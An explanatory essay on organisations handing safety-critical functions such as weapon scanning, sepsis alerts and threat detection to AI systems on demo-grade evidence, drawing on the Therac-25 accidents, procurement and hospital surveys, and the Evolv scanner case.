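# Handing Safety-Critical Functions to AI Systems on Too Little Evidence

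## What it means to hand a safety function to an AI system

Airports, hospitals, banks and software companies use AI systems for work meant to prevent harm, such as finding a knife in a bag, detecting that a patient is getting worse, catching a payment to a sanctioned company, or blocking a dangerous command from another program. People or simpler machines used to do most of this work, and in each case somebody had to decide that the AI system was ready to take over some or all of it. Often that person had little evidence beyond a demonstration, a test the seller had run, or a pilot of a few weeks.

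A safety-critical function is a task meant to detect, prevent or limit serious harm, so its failure lets harm through. Engineers tend to define the term more narrowly. *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for military equipment, defines a function as safety-critical if its failure "will directly result in" an accident in one of the two most severe categories, which start at permanent partial disability, three people in hospital or a loss of $1 million. The word "directly" suits brakes and fuses but fits a bag scanner badly, because a missed knife hurts nobody until someone uses it. The broader definition covers such checks too.

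Some of these functions are security functions, which guard against people who intend harm. Someone who wants to bring a weapon into a stadium, for example, can study the scanner at the gate and adapt. Compliance functions check conduct against rules meant to prevent harm, as when a bank compares a transfer with a sanctions list. A mistake there may go unnoticed until an auditor or prosecutor looks, perhaps years later. Physical and clinical safety functions guard against accidents and illness. No one is trying to evade a hospital's alarm for sepsis, the body's runaway response to an infection, but patients differ from one hospital to the next.

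### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a system authority over a function, and an organisation can give a little or a lot.

| Degree | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Produces a finding or a score | Decide every case |
| Acts unless a person objects | Announces an action and carries it out after a delay | Stop an action in time, if they are watching |
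| Acts, with a sample reviewed | Carries out every action | Check some of the cases afterwards |
| Acts alone | Carries out every action | Learn of a failure if harm comes to light |

Engineers have drawn up scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents (AI software that takes actions itself), traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. It takes its own levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

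Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple job. So judging a system good enough for a safety function does not settle how much authority it should get.

The label on an arrangement can also be wrong. Approval becomes rubber-stamping when the approver stops paying attention, and Feng and colleagues point out that if one easy click lets an agent do something risky, the risk is close to that of an agent with no approver. An advisory system can involve an even larger handover. Suppose a sepsis alarm only "advises" nurses, but they come to rely on it and stop checking patients for whom it doesn't sound. The system now acts alone for those patients, who include every sepsis case it misses. How people handle the cases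 the system clears is a better guide to the degree of delegation than the wording of the contract.

The Department of Defense also grades software by its autonomy and authority and, unlike the user-role scales, by whether the design has redundancy to tolerate a fault. A person told to monitor the system is weak redundancy. In its standard, the department ranks procedures and training as the least effective protection against a hazard and advises against relying on them alone where the harm could be severe.

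### Error rates and the human baseline

A system that checks cases can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most systems have a setting that lowers one rate while raising the other. A more sensitive scanner, for example, misses fewer knives but flags more umbrellas. A miss rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same setting, because a scanner that flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

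The base rate is the share of checked cases that are dangerous. For most safety functions it is very low, which makes accuracy a nearly useless measure. If one bag in a thousand holds a weapon, a machine that clears every bag is right 99.9% of the time and has a miss rate of 100%. A low base rate also means that most alarms can be false even when the system is good.

The human baseline is the measured performance, on the same cases, of the people or process that the system would replace. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a human formerly did. Under that definition, people were already doing the job with some degree of success. Without a figure for how well they did it, nobody can tell whether a miss rate of 10% is a disaster or a great improvement. The cases have to match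 because comparing staff on a chaotic Saturday night with a machine on a tidy test set would be unfair.

### Demo-grade evidence and premature delegation

Demo-grade evidence comes from few cases, under conditions that the seller or developer chose, with no comparison to the people the system would replace. Usually nobody has measured an outcome either. A failure that happens one time in two hundred will probably not appear in so few cases. A seller who chooses the conditions can demonstrate a scanner on a knife it is able to find, with no laptop lying on top. If nobody followed up the cases that the system cleared, the test can show how many alarms the system raised or how much the staff liked it, but not how many dangerous cases it let through.

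Such evidence can justify a longer test, or a trial in which the old check continues unchanged, but not removing the people who would catch what the system misses.

Delegation is premature when the authority given to a system exceeds what the evidence supports, however things turn out afterwards. A hospital that hands its sepsis alerts to an untested program and then has a good year has still delegated prematurely. Although patients care about results, whoever approves the handover has to decide before the results exist, and an organisation that mistakes a lucky result for a sound method will use the method again on the next system. By the same reasoning, a single failure does not prove that a well-tested handover was premature. The evidence needed also depends on how much authority the system is given. The same three-week pilot may be enough for a system that advises a nurse who examines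 every patient anyway, but far too little for one that acts alone.

Organisations tend to give AI systems too much authority partly because the savings are visible sooner than the misses. The queue is shorter on the first day, and the wage bill is lower by the end of the month. False alarms are also visible at once, because somebody opens the bag and finds an umbrella. But when the system misses a weapon or a disease, the bag goes through or the patient goes home, and the log records another normal case. The miss comes to light only if harm follows, someone suspects the system, and the records are good enough to trace it. Even a bad system can get through its first year without a known miss if the cases it is meant to catch are rare.

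### Misuse, disuse, abuse, and the opposite error

Researchers had words for related mistakes well before today's AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to let the machine bias their decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which often arise because nobody considered the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

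Abuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, occurs when designers automate a function and managers install the automation without due regard for the consequences for human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. It is the closest older concept to premature delegation because it places the error with the people who decide to automate, not with those who work beside the machine. But abuse concerns how automation affects the remaining workers' attention and eventually their skill, whereas premature delegation concerns whether anyone had grounds to believe that the system could do the job. A hospital could delegate prematurely without abuse if it carefully redesigned its nurses' work around an alarm that nobody had tested. In practice, one probably leads to the other. Parasuraman and Riley say that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, and a manager who cuts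 staff on the strength of a demonstration also removes the people best placed to notice when the system misses something.

Keeping a poor human check when a better system exists also leads to deaths, and "disuse" is an older term for something close to this. Suppose the staff at a checkpoint miss 30 weapons in every 100, and a properly tested system misses 10. For every 100 weapons that arrive while the organisation decides whether to switch, 20 more get through than if the system were in use. People are, if anything, less likely to notice these misses than the machine's, since hardly anyone investigates an old procedure for failing at its usual rate. Keeping a person involved does not always help either. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when the information is too complex for users to follow, they may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided by itself. An organisation that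 has never measured its human baseline cannot tell whether it is handing over the function on too little evidence or keeping a human check that performs worse than the system.

### The Therac-25

A well-documented early case of premature delegation involved ordinary software rather than AI. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from regulators' files, letters and testimony in lawsuits.

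The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's 1995 book *Safeware*, explains that X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does, and that a rotating turntable has to put a target and a filter in the beam's path before it reaches the patient. If the strong beam comes on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient gets a huge dose. On the earlier Therac-20, mechanical interlocks and independent circuits guarded against this, and the computer only added convenience to a machine that could work without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out some of the older protections, relying on software checks for much of what they had done.

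The evidence for that handover was odd. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded remaining software errors on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and "under field conditions" had reduced them. AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the number. Its quality assurance manager later told hospitals that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing. According to Leveson, when they questioned him, he clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

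Some of the Therac-25's code came from earlier models, including the Therac-20, which had injured nobody. After the Therac-25 accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated why his centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students started using it, sometimes three times a week. He found that certain unusual ways of editing the treatment settings set off the same bug that had killed two patients on a Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas. On the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam off, so the only visible effect was a blown fuse. The Therac-20 had a clean record because its hardware caught the software's faults, and AECL reused the software without all of that hardware. It is not clear that anyone at the company explicitly inferred from the Therac-20's record that the software was safe, since the quality assurance manager was apparently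 unaware that the new machine contained Therac-20 routines. AECL still trusted the software. In Leveson's account, the company took it to be safe because it was reliable, having worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

The Tyler machine alone had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, so the problem with the evidence was which cases it covered, not how many. The fault appeared only when an operator corrected an entry very quickly, as people do once they have done it hundreds of times. After the first Tyler overdose, in March 1986, AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. Three weeks later, the same error injured a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce it, and had to practise before he could type fast enough to do so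 at will.

The overdoses were also very hard to detect. The beam overwhelmed the machine's own detectors, and in the first Tyler accident the console showed only 6 of the requested 202 units delivered. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed. (A therapist at another clinic reported around 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days.) The Tyler operator was nominally supervising the machine, but as Leveson and Turner observe, operators cannot verify what they have no means of detecting. The patients' reactions were the only real sign that something was seriously wrong, and staff discounted even those. In Marietta, Georgia, a woman said to the technician "You burned me" and was told that this was not possible. In Yakima, Washington, staff even X-rayed a patient's heating pad to look for a cause. Their physicist later wrote that they did not believe there had been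 an overdose because AECL had told them a recent repair had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner also cite a US government study which found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

In September 1985, before either death in Tyler, a consultant to an Ontario clinic recommended a check on the Therac-25's turntable that did not depend on the computer. Canadian regulators asked AECL for one that November. AECL agreed to add it only after the sixth accident, along with a hardware circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse. In the meantime, the FDA had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment, but allowed exceptions for patients whose need outweighed the risk. Leveson and Turner criticize almost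 everyone involved, but they grant that deciding when to forbid a device that also saves lives "has no simple answer".

Thirty years later, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that software was still replacing standard interlocks in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and that confidence in reused software was "still rampant". She had spent three decades taking part in investigations of accidents that involved software, or reading the reports. She wrote that in every one of these accidents, someone had used a calculated probability to convince the decision makers that the accident could not occur.

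## How organisations decide and what evidence they have

The decision makers in the accidents that Leveson studied had at least seen a number, even if nobody could justify it. Many organisations that buy AI today don't see even that. Researchers have studied purchases by US cities, hospitals and corporate security teams. Much of the AI in those studies handles tasks such as scheduling or answering residents' questions, so the figures are only a rough guide to how organisations buy safety-critical systems. But the same offices also buy gunshot detectors and sepsis alarms under the same rules.

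### How AI gets into a city government

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees who handle technology or its purchase in seven US cities. All seven cities used AI from outside suppliers, and five could not build their own.

In a formal purchase, the city describes what it needs and sellers reply with written proposals. A purchasing specialist in one city showed the researchers how ten colleagues scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then picked three sellers to give a live demonstration. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use any paywalled system, so the demonstration may be the only time city staff see the product working before the city commits to paying for it. After problems appeared in use, several employees regretted the terms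 they had agreed to.

A lot of AI reaches cities without going through that careful process. Employees can use a city payment card for purchases below a certain price, without competing bids or negotiation. Free and donated tools also fall below the threshold. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has signed, often without renegotiating anything. A procurement director explained that the thresholds sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a tolerable measure for office furniture, but a free program can miss as many dangerous cases as an expensive one. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI in these ways. Nineteen interviews can't really establish a proportion, and the sample leaned towards large cities, but staff in smaller cities were more likely to feel behind.

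Cities sometimes acquired AI features without buying them, because suppliers added them to software the cities were already using under contract. Some suppliers refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others struggled to turn off features embedded in software they needed. If a supplier adds an AI filter to an emergency call system in this way, the city may delegate a safety function to AI without anyone there having decided to.

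Cities that asked questions often got no answer. Sellers said the information was proprietary, even when the city only wanted accuracy figures for different groups of residents. One city required an AI review before purchase, and the official in charge turned down a seller who wouldn't share basic performance information. Reviewers elsewhere couldn't block purchases, and some went ahead even though the seller had failed to meet the city's standards. Getting figures didn't always help either. One privacy manager wondered how her department was supposed to know whether a seller's figure was any good. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing with the seller what would happen if it gave wrong answers.

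One of the seven cities had a gunshot detection system, which is safety-critical because a missed shot can mean that no help comes. Staff wanted to know whether it was still working well, but the seller provided neither results nor advice on how to test it, so staff devised their own measures. Only four of the 19 interviewees described evaluating systems themselves, and seven thought the seller should do it. Some employees saw a problem with relying on the seller, which has little reason to report bad news about its own product.

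### What sellers disclose

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, tried to get better answers from sellers with a standard form, the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions, including how sellers measure performance and what the current results are. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people on the selling side and ten in government.

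Sellers explained what their products were for much better than how well they performed. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the seller named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Other sellers gave a number without describing the cases it was based on, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No seller reported results on public test data, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same cases. Several answered the performance question with business results, and one promised to cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%.

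Part of the reason is that the coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so they serve as free advertising. One seller wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Sellers also worried about public-records law, which lets competitors request what a company has written to a government agency. This explains why they keep quiet about their methods, but it is a weak reason to withhold a miss rate, which reveals almost nothing about how a product works. A third group had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and couldn't describe training data they had never seen, though they could still have tested their own products.

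Some buyers didn't press sellers very hard for evidence. A finance specialist in one city said she didn't care about the programming and wanted to know how the product solved the problem. That was a reasonable question, and a measured error rate would have partly answered it. Without such figures, agencies often took security certificates, such as SOC 2 or ISO, as a sign that the company was well run. Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificate exists for how an AI system behaves. The coalition mainly checked whether sellers had filled in the form completely.

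Sellers may reveal more in private, so the forms may not show everything that buyers eventually learned. One seller said that sharing more had led to better opportunities in state and local government. An agency that relies on the form alone is buying with the kind of evidence a demo provides, or none. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation and adding audits, pilots or tests.

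### The market for lemons

If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, the products may get worse. The economist George Akerlof made this argument in 1970, using "lemon", American slang for a bad car, to mean any product whose defects the buyer discovers only after the sale.

Suppose half the weapon scanners on the market are good and worth $100,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $40,000. Sellers know which are good but buyers don't, so buyers will pay no more than the average, $70,000. If a good scanner costs $80,000 to make, its maker loses money on every sale and stops selling it. The maker of a bad scanner does very well at $70,000, until buyers notice that the good ones have gone and stop paying more than $40,000. In a market with many grades of quality, the best products leave first, which lowers the average. Buyers then offer less, and the next best products leave too.

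The problem is worse for safety functions in one respect, because reputation gives the buyer less protection. The owner of a bad car finds out within weeks and tells the neighbours, but the owner of a bad scanner may never find out. On the other hand, the sellers in Akerlof's model know the quality of what they are selling, whereas an AI company that has never measured its product's miss rate may sincerely believe the product is good.

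*Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (Debate Security, 2020) applied the argument to computer security, where companies were already buying detection products they couldn't assess. Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people for it, about half of them heads of security at large companies and government bodies. Garrison Technology, which sells security products, paid for his time. About 90% of the interviewees said the technology was less effective than it needed to be. One technology chief guessed that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool does its job, 19% look into it, and 1% test it fully, and other interviewees broadly agreed. More than half of the security heads said they relied on advice from their peers, most of whom hadn't tested the product either if the guess is roughly right.

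Hubback also explains why neither buyers nor sellers raise standards on their own. A buyer who insists on thorough testing pays more than its competitors and gets the product later. A seller who spends an extra year improving detection reaches the market late with an advantage that customers can't see, so it makes more sense to spend the money on persuasion. Hubback cites an analysis that found six large security companies had put 41% of their revenue into sales and marketing.

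These are opinions about products, which Hubback didn't measure. He also suggested the economic explanation to the interviewees after his open questions, and agreement from people who already saw a problem doesn't confirm much. Yearly investment in security companies roughly tripled between 2015 and 2019, whereas in the simple version of Akerlof's story the market shrinks. The part about incentives is more convincing, because a seller gains little from a low miss rate that no customer asks about. Judging by the fact sheets, this hasn't changed much since 2020.

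### What hospitals check

A hospital can check a predictive model by comparing its predictions with records of what happened to the hospital's patients. Each year the American Hospital Association asks hospitals about their technology, including what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on their own data. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers for 2023. According to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, which summarises their paper in *Health Affairs*, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, 61% evaluated them for accuracy, and 44% evaluated them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others.

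Federal researchers Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) then compared 2023 with 2024 in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They counted hospitals that evaluated any of their models separately from those that evaluated most or all.

| Evaluation on the hospital's own data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, any models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
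| Bias, any models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch, any models | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring after launch, most or all models | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's 61% evidently corresponds to the 63% in the second row, so comparing it with the 82% for 2024 would wrongly suggest a large increase. The share of hospitals that evaluated any of their models barely changed, but the share that evaluated most or all of them rose considerably in a single year. Even so, nearly three in ten hospitals could not say in 2024 that they had tested most of their models for accuracy.

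The improvement was also limited to hospitals that belong to a larger system, where the share testing most or all models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals, which were already testing less, it went from 44% to 41%. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. Even so, 15% of respondents in 2024 didn't know whether anyone had evaluated the models for accuracy, while only about 3% said nobody had evaluated any. For bias, 21% didn't know.

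Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed the same 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. They found that 46.7% of hospitals using predictive models tested most or all of them for both accuracy and bias and also monitored them after launch. Another 32.6% did none of these three checks that consistently. More than a quarter of these hospitals had already begun using generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, in their patient records system.

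Even the better figures need some discounting, because only about half of the hospitals replied and they were describing their own conduct. A hospital could answer yes whether it had tested a model on 50 patients or 50,000, and whether it had done so before staff began to rely on the model or long after. The question covers both billing software and sepsis alarms. The 71% is best read as an upper limit on the share of hospitals with good evidence for most of their models.

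Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that the share of hospitals with generative AI in their records system rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. They give no figures on evaluation, so it isn't clear whether evaluation kept up with adoption.

### What security teams measure

Most security teams now use AI to watch their company's computers for intruders. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a training company whose surveys are sponsored by security vendors. Although 79% used AI, only 36% had built it into a defined way of working. According to Crowley, the rest used it individually, without systematic validation.

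*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a second SANS survey, reports how practitioners judge whether the AI works. It found that 45% tracked the time and money the AI saved. Only 25% tracked the share of real threats it caught, which also gives the miss rate, and 17% formally tracked its false-alarm rate. Bromiley, who works for a security company, warns that a team watching only efficiency may not notice missed threats until there is an incident. In 41% of cases, teams ran the AI in parallel with older systems, which gives them something to compare it with.

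These teams are generally aware of AI's limitations. Some 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier, and about two-thirds said it had misdirected them at least once in the past twelve months. While 49% would trust AI to classify threats without human involvement, only 30% would trust it to confirm that a threat was real.

Most of them don't let it act alone, either. Only 7% of the AI users in Bromiley's survey called their system fully autonomous. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 14% of respondents let AI take some action against threats independently, 70% required a person's approval, and 13% let it only make recommendations. Executives were about twice as likely as threat analysts to report high autonomy (18% against 9%). The two groups may have worked at different companies, or some executives may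 not know how their own teams work.

The 70% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the approver never sees an intrusion that the AI has dismissed as harmless. The sepsis alarm that only "advises" nurses has the same problem.

### The pressures on a buyer

A shortage of staff often leads people to buy the tools on little evidence, even though they know the tools make mistakes. The security leaders in Crowley's survey said that headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced people were the biggest limits on what they could fund. Crowley adds that technology budgets move faster than approvals for new posts. A manager who needs two more analysts may find that the company will pay for software this quarter but won't discuss salaries until next year. The shortage also leaves nobody free to test the software when it arrives.

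The budget process doesn't supply the missing evidence. Three-quarters of the leaders used information about current threats in daily operations, but only 26% used it to decide what to spend money on. Crowley attributes this to annual budgets that follow sellers' proposals, past spending and executives' instinct. A seller's proposal will estimate the hours saved but is unlikely to estimate the intrusions missed, so the finance department has no figure to weigh against the savings.

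Organisations also choose technology under time pressure. Security heads told Hubback that they spent their days on emergencies, and he cites another survey in which they spent less time selecting technology than on any other task. One of them described the approach as "field it and then fix it". This can work for a fault that users notice, such as an awkward menu, but not for missed detections that nobody notices.

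A hurried buyer will look at what others have done. Suppose one hospital runs a three-week pilot of a sepsis alarm and likes it, and ten more buy the alarm on its recommendation. The twelfth hospital sees eleven satisfied customers, but only one of them ran a pilot. Copying others is also safer for the person who signs the contract. Hubback's interviewees repeated the saying that nobody gets fired for buying IBM. He also found that company leaders tended to invest enough to match their peers, reasoning that they would then have met their responsibilities even if an attack succeeded.

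Getting AI from an existing supplier can remove most of the remaining obstacles to adoption. Chang and colleagues found that 90% of hospitals with the market-leading patient records system used predictive AI in 2024, against 50% of hospitals with other systems. Some of that gap arises because the leader's customers are bigger and richer. But after allowing for size, finances and several other differences, Richwine and colleagues still found that customers of Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2025. When the model is already inside the records system, the hospital needs no new supplier and no new connection to its data. Testing is then almost the only work left, and it starts to seem optional.

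Bundling doesn't necessarily mean less testing, though. Among AI users, 80% of those with the leading system had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of the others. Users of the leading system may have more staff, or the supplier may make testing easier. Hospitals that developed their own models were also more likely to evaluate them locally, according to a report on Nong's study in MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

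An organisation that saves money by using an AI system usually doesn't suffer the harm when the system fails. A hospital that relies on a sepsis alarm saves on nurses' time, but the patient is harmed if the alarm misses the sepsis. A court may make the hospital pay for some of the harm, but only if somebody traces it to the alarm. Contracts can also shift some of the cost, and one official whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed negotiated with sellers over who would pay if residents sued the city. But an employee who buys a tool with a payment card accepts the seller's terms without negotiating.

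### The case for the buyers

Many buyers are doing what they can, but testing is difficult and expensive. A city that wants to test a gunshot detector has no collection of recorded gunshots to test it on, and a small hospital may not see enough sepsis in a year to learn much. A telecommunications company told Hubback that each detailed set of tests cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars. It would be wasteful for 500 town councils to each pay for the same test of the same product, but no single council gains enough from the result to pay for it on behalf of the rest.

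Cities don't have much leverage over sellers. The sellers in Johnson's study turned down cities with more than half a million residents, so a town of 20,000 is unlikely to do better. Some cities could not leave suppliers that had failed them, and one that had trouble reaching its supplier found that its contract allowed it five support calls. To prove to a court or regulator that a product doesn't work, a city would need data that the seller won't release.

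Waiting is also risky, because the work continues while the buyer looks for evidence. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that two-thirds of security teams can't keep pace with their alerts, and that in many organisations nearly half of the alerts go uninvestigated. Teams miss any real attack behind those alerts, so the human baseline for them is a miss rate of 100%.

This is a good argument for using AI on the alerts that nobody opens. A system that misses half of the real attacks among them would still catch the other half, provided that its false alarms don't take up the time analysts spend on other alerts. The argument doesn't apply to the alerts that analysts already investigate, because the same system could easily do worse than they do. A company that buys the system for the unopened alerts therefore needs a separate reason to cut the analysts who investigate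 the others.

The defence that testing is impossible fits a town council or an independent hospital much better than a large hospital system with its own data scientists and millions of patient records. Three-quarters of the system-affiliated hospitals using AI say they test most of their models, so the rest can't credibly claim this. An untested alarm poses the same risk to a patient whether the hospital couldn't afford to test it or chose not to.

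A buyer with little evidence and no leverage can still decide how much authority to give the system. One city in Johnson's study had a cooperative supplier, which disclosed the limitations of its autonomous drones. The city then refined its rules to keep the drones out of environments where their accuracy was low.

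## Judging demonstrations, paid tests and certificates

A buyer who presses a seller for evidence will usually get something, such as a demonstration, a happy customer's phone number, a study or an auditor's certificate, but rarely an error rate. For a safety function, the buyer needs the miss rate, the false-alarm rate at the same setting, and the human baseline. Most of the evidence sellers offer does not establish these figures. The table ranks that evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

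| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live demonstration | The product runs and detects what the seller brought | Error rates on ordinary cases | Can we choose the cases? |
| Reference customer | Staff can live with the product | How many dangerous cases got through | How would you know if it had missed one? |
| Benchmark score | How several products do on one fixed set of cases | How they do on your cases | How do these cases differ from ours? |
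| Seller-funded study | Measured results, sometimes against people | Whether the seller shaped the test or cut bad results | Can we read the full report, including what you removed? |
| Certificate | An auditor checked a stated list of things | Anything not on the list | What did the auditor test? |
| Independent test | Error rates under stated conditions | Error rates at your site, with your staff | Which items, and at what setting? |
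| Controlled trial in use | Whether real work goes better with the system | Whether it would go as well with fewer people | What did staff still do in the trial that they would stop doing here? |

This order has exceptions. A careful study that the seller paid for can be better evidence than a careless one by an outsider. A certificate can be excellent evidence of how a company looks after its data even if it provides no evidence about detection.

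A demonstration is much more informative if the buyer supplies the test items. Benchmarks are especially useful for comparing products, but a developer who knows the test cases can tune its product to them. In a controlled trial, an organisation randomly chooses which entrances, wards or weeks get the new system, keeps the old check for the rest, and compares the results. Any other change during the trial, such as a new head of security, then affects both groups. Such trials are expensive, and if the harm is very rare, even a long one may include too few dangerous cases for a useful comparison.

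### What Evolv promised

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sells a weapons scanner called Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. Visitors walk between two upright sensors without stopping or emptying their pockets. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the sensors use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Evolv says its AI can then tell a weapon from a laptop or a bunch of keys.

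Evolv's chief executive at the time, Peter George, repeatedly claimed that the scanners could recognise every gun and bomb in the world, as well as "all the large tactical knives". The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) also reports that someone asked George at an investor conference in June 2022 whether Evolv would have stopped the shooting in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman had just killed 19 students and two teachers. George replied that the system would find a weapon on anyone who went through it ("We won't miss it"), but the Uvalde gunman had started firing before he entered the building.

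Evolv also told customers that they could cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. This was perhaps the most consequential claim for safety, because the saving comes from removing guards who might have found what the scanner missed.

### The report that Evolv called independent

For years, Evolv's best public evidence was a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi. In it, Express scored 2.84 out of 3, and many types of gun set off the alarm every time.

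NCS4 had also written a private version, which IPVM, a company that researches surveillance products, obtained through a freedom of information request and shared with the BBC. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that NCS4 scored Express at 1.3 out of 3 for large knives in this version. The scanner had missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, or about ten times. Ten misses are enough to refute a claim that it detects every large knife, though 24 walkthroughs are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Using a single score for all weapons also obscured the weak results on knives, because the results on guns were strong.

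Emails showed that an Evolv employee, working in a draft with tracked changes, had deleted the 1.3 score, a statement that knives "were not consistently detected", and another that the system was "incapable of detecting every knife". NCS4 denied that it had let Evolv edit the report directly and said it used tracked changes to collect feedback. Either way, the private findings that the employee deleted were missing from the public version.

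Evolv advertised the result as the work of a "fully independent" third party. The Intercept found that the company had paid for the research without disclosing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that Evolv had also helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored luncheons at its conferences.

Evolv argued that publishing the scanner's weak spots would help people smuggle weapons past it, and said it explained the limitations privately to customers. The first point is reasonable, and the BBC itself withheld the types of knife that Express had missed. But a seller can keep those types secret without advertising a near-perfect score, and a buyer can read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. NCS4 had recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

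In February 2024 Evolv also said that a UK government security agency was among several testers that had found Express highly effective, but when journalists checked, it turned out that the agency doesn't do that kind of testing. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, Evolv then said that a British firm, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner to the agency's standards. Metrix agreed that it had tested the scanner but said it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because judging the results was not its job. A product can do badly in an independent test, so "independently tested" means little to a buyer who hasn't seen the results.

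### The stabbing in Utica

The school district in Utica, New York, bought Express for 13 schools in March 2022 and installed it over the summer. The system cost $3.7 million, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*.

That October, a law enforcement officer at a parents' night accidentally tested the scanner with the simplest possible item, his service revolver. He walked through twice, and no alarm sounded. School officials contacted Evolv, which told them to set the sensitivity to its highest level. The scanner later identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. On 31 October a student carried a large knife through it at Proctor High School and stabbed another student repeatedly.

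The district's investigation concluded that the system "was not designed to detect knives". The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors for another $250,000, but kept Express in the other 12 schools because it couldn't afford to get rid of it. Staff later found three more knives on students, all because somebody reported them. The students told the superintendent, Brian Nolan, that they had walked right through the scanners.

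The FTC reports that officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing, which led to a false-alarm rate of 50%. The Intercept reports that they raised it before the stabbing, so they may have done so more than once. At a 50% false-alarm rate, staff have to stop half of the students who are carrying nothing dangerous, and searching their bags takes up the guard time that Evolv promised to save.

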